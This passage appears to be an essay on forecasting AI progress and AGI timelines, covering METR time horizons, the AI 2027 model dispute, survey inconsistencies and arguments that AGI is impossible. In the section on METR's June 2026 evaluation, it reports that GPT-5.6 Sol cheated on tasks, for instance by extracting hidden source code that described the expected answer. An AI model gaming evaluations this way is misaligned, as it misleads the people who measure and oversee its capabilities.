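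With ten past steps, the variance is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 units one step ahead and 10 + 100/10 = 20 units ten steps ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 4.3 times larger at ten steps than at one. A forecaster who is typically off by 10% after one year will typically be off by about 50% after ten. When she projects further ahead than her data go back, the error in her estimated growth rate adds more to the variance than the shocks do.

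The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tended to follow good years, and bad years to follow bad ones. When they allowed for this, the model fit the data. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than projected in forecasts more than eleven years ahead, though they had fewer technologies to test at that distance.

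The test makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving and dropped thirteen that were not, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Anyone who projects AI progress today has likewise chosen a technology because it has been improving, and the error formula doesn't include the risk that AI will turn out to be like the thirteen that were dropped.

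Using a different law does not help much. Moore's law, as Farmer and Lafond generalise it, relates a technology's cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement on a forecast is weak evidence that it is right.

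### From twelve hours to a working month

METR's time horizon gives AI forecasters a series to project. METR runs each AI agent several times on every task in its suite and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled human, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They forecast that the horizon would reach month-long tasks within five years, assuming that these results would carry over to real software work.

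Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so getting there takes 3.8 doublings. In January, METR (2026) had given three doubling times, for trends that start in different years:

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 337 days | January 2027 |
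| 2023 | 131 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 747 days | February 2028 |

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they used more years of data, up to the sixteen years they tested, which favours the slowest of these trends. But old data help only if the rate of progress is stable, and the horizon's growth seems to have sped up in 2024, possibly because AI companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November trend doesn't yet show a slowdown. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months on that trend, or grows about tenfold a year, and reaches a month of work in 2027.

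In March, METR (2026) also explained that a mistake in its fitting procedure had raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. The forum commenter tdko noted that fixing it reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. Because the mistake exaggerated the difference between old and new models, the doubling times from January were probably slightly too short.

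Farmer and Lafond's results allow a rough estimate of the error in these dates. They found that technologies that improve faster do so more erratically, with *K* equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. At a doubling time of 196 days, the logarithm of the horizon grows by about 1.29 a year, which makes *K* about 1. With six past yearly steps and a projection two years ahead, the typical error in that logarithm is √(2 + 4/6) ≈ 1.6, or about fifteen months of progress. The estimate of February 2028 could therefore easily be wrong by more than a year either way. The size of the error is also uncertain, because this calculation extends their relationship to a rate of improvement well above that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they studied.

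Projections of AI progress can also fail much sooner than that. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it gave a median prediction that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it projected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, about five months after that data ended. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a level that the earlier paper had not expected for years.

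To forecast AGI from a chart of time horizons, a forecaster has to infer that the trend will continue, that the measure tracks real work, and that AI able to do real work at that level will bring about AGI. Good evidence for one of these inferences may not support the others.

### What the task suite can measure

METR's suite has 228 tasks. When METR expanded it in January, 31 of them were listed at eight hours or more of human work, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the rest. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so a time horizon of a month is far outside the range the suite covers.

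A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours, and METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. METR also found that the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

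The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

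These uncertainties affect the long-run trend less than they affect any single measurement. METR (2026) says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope over several orders of magnitude is similar either way. But forecasters often publish error bands that omit uncertainty about the sample of tasks, which METR considers the most important source of uncertainty in its measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), for example, projects when the horizon will reach a work month and a work year, but calculates its error bands only by resampling the models 10,000 times.

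AI time horizons may also lack a consistent unit. Farmer and Lafond could measure electricity in dollars per kilowatt-hour, and a kilowatt-hour in 1960 was the same as one today. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look too fast while models passed through the easy range, but it can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

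In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with the attempts in which it caught the model cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
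|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about twenty months of progress at 131 days per doubling. This difference comes entirely from a rule about scoring. METR did not endorse any of the three figures. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

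That was a sensible judgement about one model, but forecasters can't count it as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR used the trend to reach it. AI capabilities may have kept improving as before, but the suite could no longer show whether they had, since METR already regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Forecasters need longer tasks to find out whether AI can do a month of work, but building those tasks and timing people on them is slow and expensive.

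### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the answers. People in most jobs rely on what they already know about a project, deal with colleagues, and produce work that a program can't score. METR likens the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone familiar with the work. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people.

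Horizons vary even more with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Companies can train models on any task that a program can score, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities.

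If the gap between the tests and real work stays constant, it only delays the forecast. If the time horizon is 50 times shorter on real work than on the tests, it is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other kinds of work, which supports a constant gap. But if AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, the delay will keep growing. In *Think Fast*, the doubling time ranged from 246 days for mathematics and science to 387 days for language and reasoning, though the estimates are noisy. Naam argues from records of work inside OpenAI and Google that real work is improving much more slowly. But METR's assessment of Anthropic found research going about twice as fast as in the past, which suggests that at least some of the gains carry over to real work.

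A 50% chance of success is little use to someone who can't easily check the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copies METR's data and gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, against 12 hours at 50%. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.6, which means the curve reaches a 98% chance of success only for tasks that take a person about a minute. METR warns that its data can't support estimates at very high reliability, and it thinks its curves are too shallow, so the true figure is probably longer. Still, someone who needs an AI to be right nearly every time can delegate much less than the 50% horizon suggests.

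METR adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take longer to fix. To estimate a productivity gain from a time horizon, researchers would have to measure how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

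### Timeline models and the dispute over *AI 2027*

A timeline model combines the three inferences into a calculation that produces a date. Brundage (2015) was an early advocate of such models in *Modeling Progress in AI*. He complained that people had strong opinions about the pace of AI but rarely stated their assumptions precisely enough to test. He wanted models to include hardware, algorithms and the effort of human researchers, and to account for how these interact. For example, faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms.

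Many later models project computing power. Suppose that spending on the largest training runs doubles each year, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result. Effective computation then grows by

2 × 1.4 × 2 = 5.6 times a year

If AGI needs a million times more effective computation than today's largest run, companies will reach that level in about 8 years. If it needs a billion times more, they will take about 12. If spending stops growing, the first estimate rises from 8 years to more than 13. These estimates use measured growth rates, but nobody has measured how much computation AGI needs. Some modellers have based that figure on the human brain, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a very shaky assumption. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to try to break these models, as researchers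 do with climate models, and to compare the predictions with what happens.

The AI Futures Project instead starts mainly from coding ability. In simplified form, its forecasters project METR's horizon to the point where AI can automate the coding in AI research, then estimate how much faster research would go from there. This avoids comparisons with the brain, but the forecasters have to decide what horizon counts as automated coding and whether and how the doubling time will change before AI reaches it.

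The blogger titotal attacked the model behind *AI 2027* in a long critique in June 2025. In part of the model, growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, all the later ones together take a limited amount of time, however many there are:

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T*

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10*T*. With a first doubling of 131 days, that happens in about three and a half years.

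titotal objected that the starting horizon then hardly matters. Suppose the target is a work year of 2,000 hours. Under ordinary exponential growth, starting at one minute instead of one hour delays the date by 5.9 doublings, or about 770 days. In the superexponential version the delay is only about 190 days. A model that claims to project METR's measurements should depend more on what METR measured. titotal also argued that neither theory nor data supported the curve, and that many other curves fit the same few points while giving very different futures.

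The data available at the time supported titotal's position. Kwa and colleagues had found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which also becomes infinite at a definite date. When *Think Fast* later refitted a hyperbolic curve to resampled versions of its own data, the date at which the curve became infinite varied widely. In August 2025, when the best model had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, tdko pointed out that the superexponential line on an *AI 2027* graph reached four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached about 66 minutes.

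The corrected model addressed some of the criticisms but kept superexponential growth as a possibility. The main argument for this was that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. METR's note on limitations calls this a good argument. It shows that growth has to become faster than exponential at some point before AGI, if AGI arrives at all, but not when. The change might come at a horizon of a month or of a century.

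At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one that forecast automated coding a few years later, largely because the group now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. The new model still has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. METR points out that changing this parameter can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it from. During 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again.

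This model has an advantage over an unexplained guess because titotal could examine its assumptions, show which one mattered most and get its authors to make corrections. But a reader who sees METR's points on a graph may assume that those points determine the forecast date, when a parameter supported by hardly any data can move that date by 22 years.

Longer horizons will not remove all of this uncertainty, because longer tasks are harder to define. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and METR's suite contains no such tasks. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could run the whole project alone. METR says that its tasks do not determine which interpretation is right.

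### What the trend depends on

Popper complained that people who rely on a trend cannot imagine what would stop it. AI forecasters can answer by listing the conditions the trend depends on. For the time horizon to keep doubling at its recent pace, companies need more chips, electricity to run them, money for both, and new methods for using the chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) quantifies part of this list. In its model, the horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. A doubling time of 131 days would become 262, and the 3.8 doublings from 12 hours to a month would take 2.7 years instead of 1.4. The model assumes that AI systems won't set off runaway progress by improving their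 own algorithms without a matching growth in chips, so anyone who expects such runaway progress will reject the result.

The condition that spending keeps growing at the same rate will eventually fail. A company that spent $10 billion on computing this year and tripled its spending annually would need $2.4 trillion five years from now. Farmer and Lafond's formula treats a slowdown as a random shock, but a forecaster can often predict one by looking at budgets, which is a good reason not to project the curve mechanically.

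Popper allowed conditional predictions, such as a forecast of how fast the horizon will grow if computing power grows at a certain rate. To give an unconditional date, a forecaster must also predict the supply of chips, power and money. She has some evidence for the next few years, because companies plan data centres and power supplies well in advance. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are informative because they reflect the economics of hardware and the decisions of investors with money at stake. The forecaster has very little evidence about supply twenty years ahead.

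New methods are harder to predict because nobody can place an order for them. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that forecasting innovation sounds like a contradiction in terms. Yet transistors got cheaper at a fairly steady rate over the 38 years in their data, even though engineers at the start could not have described the methods used at the end. If many modest discoveries keep arriving at a similar rate, forecasters can project the trend without knowing what those discoveries will be. This is the best defense of extrapolation against Popper, but it is much weaker if the next stage of AI depends on a single rare idea.

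A slowdown in the growth of computing power would help show what the trend depends on. If growth in the horizon slowed in proportion, forecasters would have good reason to base later projections on the supply of chips. If the horizon kept growing at the same pace, new methods would have to be contributing more than the compute model allows, and the supply of chips would be a poor guide to the date.

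## How a failed forecast differs from an incoherent one

Critics of AI forecasting make several complaints that are easy to confuse. Masrani calls it nonsensical to say that AGI will arrive within fifty years, Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has justified a p(doom), and titotal argues that the model behind *AI 2027* had too little data to support it. Others point out that AGI has failed to arrive by dates that experts gave. A forecast can be open to one complaint and not the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

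| Verdict | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The forecast has no definite meaning | Ask whether people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it had come true |
| Nobody can know in advance whether it is true | Ask whether any evidence that people could collect today would settle it |
| The event is impossible | Look for a proof, from mathematics or well-tested laws, that it cannot happen |
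| The evidence is too weak for the stated probability | Ask whether the same evidence would support a very different probability just as well |
| The forecast was wrong, and was either reasonable or careless | Wait for the outcome, then check what the forecaster could have known and how she used it |

More research can improve a forecast that rests on weak evidence, but it cannot improve on 50% for a fair coin, because nobody can know the result in advance. The date of AGI may be uncertain for both reasons. Playtech reports that in a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and only 19.4% thought current methods are enough. If the majority are right, the date depends on an idea nobody has had yet, which was Popper's worry, and more data on current systems would help forecasters only a little.

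### What repeated failure can show

A vague forecast can still fail clearly if the outcome is far from any borderline case. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". He did not explain how to judge this, but in 1985 no explanation was needed, because no machine could clean a hotel room, teach a class of seven-year-olds or repair a boiler.

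Simon's prediction must have meant something, because a meaningless sentence can't turn out to be false. If a hundred people had each forecast AGI for a different year since 1965, and all of them had been wrong, we would have good reason to distrust the next forecast but no reason to think any of the forecasts was incoherent.

A record of failure does not prove that the event is impossible either. By 1900, inventors had spent centuries failing to build both powered aeroplanes and perpetual motion machines. The Wright brothers flew three years later, but the laws of thermodynamics, already known by then, rule out perpetual motion. Because the two records of failure looked much the same, people needed physics to distinguish the possible machine from the impossible one.

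Failure is still some evidence of impossibility. Suppose that in 1965 an observer thought there was a 10% chance that AGI was impossible, and that if it was possible, it had a 3% chance of arriving each year. If AGI is possible, the chance of sixty years without it is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 0.16. If it is impossible, the chance is 1. After sixty years, her credence that AGI is impossible should therefore be

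0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16) ≈ 41%

The result depends heavily on the 3%. If she had expected computers to be far too slow until about 2020, she would have learned almost nothing from the decades without AGI.

A successful forecast also doesn't establish that the forecaster knew what would happen. If AGI arrived in 2032, its arrival would refute the claim that AGI is impossible, and anyone who had named that year would have shown that a person can state the right answer in advance. But if enough forecasters name different years, one of them will probably be right by luck.

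### AGI as a forecast target

Simon's wording was clear enough for 1985, but it wouldn't be today, because AI systems now do some of the work he meant and people disagree about how much of it they do well. The AI Impacts surveys show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts asked some participants about machines doing every task and others about machines doing every occupation. Portfolio and Sarma and colleagues report these median dates:

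| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions are fairly clear, but the answers contradict each other, so the answers are incoherent in a stricter sense than vague ones would be.

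Suppose one person held both views from 2023: a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047 and, say, a 25% chance that they can do every occupation by then. She should be willing to buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if machines can do every task by 2047, and to sell a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if they can do every occupation by then. If both things happen, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither happens, both tickets are worthless. In both cases she loses 25 cents, the difference between the ticket prices. If machines can do every occupation but somehow not every task, she loses $1.25.

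Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual respondent made this mistake. But both groups came from the same population of researchers, so many of them would probably have contradicted themselves if AI Impacts had asked them both questions. Readers can find a contradiction like this without waiting until 2047.

Even a carefully worded question can leave room for disagreement about what it means. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether that also covered the work of priests, therapists and professional footballers.

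### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, replied that declaring this without defining AGI muddies the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports.

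People who did use a definition reached different conclusions. Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he and Miles Brundage had drawn up, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The research firm Forrester used three criteria (learning, collaboration and building tools) and classed Astra as an early form of AGI, though it acknowledged that the model's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* compares this with the more cautious view of the AGI Society, which thinks the published evidence is not enough to say that Astra is AGI. The society also separates abilities that Astra lacks from abilities nobody has tested.

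Under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, an AGI has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the jobs that have economic value. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company has not formally claimed to have met this definition. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a benchmark of automating multi-step workflows. Neither benchmark measures what share of economically valuable work Astra could do. Sarma and colleagues define AGI similarly, but they require only work at or above human level and put less weight on autonomy, so a system could meet their definition years before it met OpenAI's.

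These people largely agree about what Astra did, but they would still disagree about whether "AGI by the end of 2026" had come true. The forecast has no definite meaning until somebody defines AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, the same data and the same definition often expect very different dates. That disagreement is about the world, and evidence can eventually settle it.

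### What resolution criteria restore, and what they leave out

Much of the argument about Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, where it also keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next and the software condenses long conversations.

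Suppose someone had forecast in early 2026 that an AI system would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. This forecast doesn't specify a test setup, and Astra reached the 90% threshold in one setup but not in the standard one. Both setups have a sensible purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this setup hid what an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. Many news outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% in the other setup with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. TNW acknowledged doing so too in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

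If the forecaster names the setup as well as the benchmark, threshold and date, anyone can quickly check whether her forecast came true. But the forecast is then only about a benchmark score. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's scores do not prove that Astra is AGI, because the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules. The forecaster could therefore predict the score exactly without knowing any more about the arrival of AGI.

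A definite question can also lose its importance before it is answered. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The 85% prediction still has a clear meaning, but the score is weaker evidence of ability than it seemed when the forecast was published.

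*2025 in AI predictions* shows the trade-off in two predictions about 2025. Elon Musk had said that by then AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The grader called this mostly false, but complained that AI's uneven abilities made the prediction hard to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) as competently as he could. The grader simply marked this one false. Taelin's definition made his claim easy to judge, but few other people would define AGI that way.

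Critics sometimes supply the criteria that a forecaster left out. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 into a checkable claim and gives it about a 6% chance. The new wording makes the disagreement much clearer, but it tests Anthropic's own prediction only if Anthropic accepts it.

### The claim that AGI is impossible

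Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody will ever build AGI. They note that computers run algorithms, and they take algorithms to implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce what human intelligence does.

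The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. They use a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half her rounds ends every two rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, a loss of about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, the average wealth has grown about 130-fold, but the typical player has half a percent of her starting wealth left, so a prediction based on the average would be badly wrong for nearly every player.

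Machine learning assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption fails for human life, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not capture. Excellent performance in training therefore does not guarantee good performance later.

But a model can succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain responds adequately to situations it has not prepared for. Evolution produced that ability without a mathematical model of it. Engineers might also produce it without one, unless a further argument shows that computers cannot have the ability.

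One argument that machines can have human-level intelligence relies on a principle from David Deutsch, the physicist who denied that anyone can assign probabilities to future discoveries. The principle holds that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to what AI companies are trying to do, which is to match human abilities by whatever method works.

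If Landgrebe and Smith are right, every forecast that AGI will arrive by some year is false, and the correct probability is zero. The forecasts would still have a meaning, and Landgrebe and Smith need them to, since they could not deny that anyone will build AGI if the term meant nothing. Similarly, before 1882 someone could have bet that a mathematician would use a compass and straightedge to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, and everyone would have understood the bet. That year Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is transcendental, which meant that the bettor could never win.

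Lindemann settled whether the circle can be squared because other mathematicians could check his proof. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no mathematics will ever model complex systems well enough to build AGI has no such proof, so a forecaster should treat it as uncertain. Suppose she gives the claim a 10% chance of being right, and would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% if AGI is possible. Her forecast should then be 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

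Landgrebe and Smith think companies' benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do, but they say that flawed benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. They also predict that machines will fail on tests that developers keep out of training, continually renew and protect against optimisation. ARC-AGI-3 has some of these features, and Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup counts somewhat against their prediction, although closed puzzles are far from the open-ended world they have in mind. If they made that objection to every test an AI system passed, they would be protecting their claim from refutation.

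### How *AI 2027* scored on 2025

Simon's prediction named only an end point, so nobody could have checked in 1966 whether it was on course. *AI 2027* included figures for the months that immediately followed its publication. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared those figures with what had happened.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
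| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each of 15 quantitative predictions, the group estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They combined these estimates within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories. The result was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. They gave about 65% as their headline figure and revised it upwards in July.

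In the scenario, AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends a good deal on the graders' choices. Without grouping, the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group them because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. That preference is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had announced it with the scenario.

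They also had two possible grades for METR's time horizon. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their 2025 model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph they had shared, because that line contained an error. The grade for how much AI was speeding up research was also low. In a comment quoted by Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about how large the effect had been at the start.

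An outside grader was more generous to the AI 2027 forecast than the forecasters were, though people have an obvious reason to grade their own forecasts generously. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the SWE-bench prediction remarkably close. It credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August, while Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same model 74.5%, probably because the model used more computing on each problem for one of the scores. The outside grader also counts a score of 82% in late September as only a month late. The forecasters had published the scenario in April, so a month was a large part of the forecast period.

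Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these were often easier to get right, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Others are hard to grade. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes seriously wrong.

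Measuring the pace of progress against a scenario also assumes that the world is following the scenario's path. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that graders should first check whether events are heading in a different direction. A single average can hide this, because a pace of 65% could mean that everything is running a little late, or that revenue is on schedule but one essential ability is not improving. In the second case, AGI might not arrive at any date the average suggests.

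### Careless forecasts and reasonable ones

Simon's prediction was careless. In 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and play draughts fairly well. He extrapolated from this to every kind of human work without giving a probability or saying which step he was least sure of.

A forecast can be wrong without being incoherent. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, reducing the computation needed for a given result. A retrospective by Scott Alexander puts the actual rate at about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition system, where progress turned out to be slower than at the frontier of AI. But she had said that this was the part of the model she was least certain about, so her readers knew where it was most likely to fail.

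Other people's forecasts from the same time also help distinguish carelessness from bad luck. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, so Lifland and Kokotajlo were not the only ones who expected faster progress on the benchmark. The same respondents predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

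A forecaster who gets a benchmark wrong need not change their date for AGI very much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they doubt that benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Slow benchmark progress would support the first view but provide little evidence about the second.

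### When changing a date is learning

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists are often right to keep a theory after one of its predictions fails. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

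To pass Lakatos's test, a revised theory must predict something new, and some of its new predictions must succeed. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, but the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first. Lakatos thought Marxists had done worse than the proponents of either. When revolution failed to come in the most industrialised countries, they explained the failure afterwards and predicted nothing new that came true.

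By this test, a forecaster who moves the date of AGI from 2030 to 2035 and changes nothing else has not learned much. But a forecaster can have a good reason to keep moving the date back. If AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median wait is always about 23 years, so the median date should move back by a year every year. A forecaster who believes this gives AGI a 46% chance of arriving within twenty years. If it does not, her Brier score on that question is 0.21, worse than the 0.01 of a rival who said 10%. Nobody can score her this way if she publishes only the median.

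In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024, which doesn't fit the complaint that AGI is always the same distance away. But an earlier date is no better confirmed than a later one, and these dates come with no new predictions that anyone could check before then.

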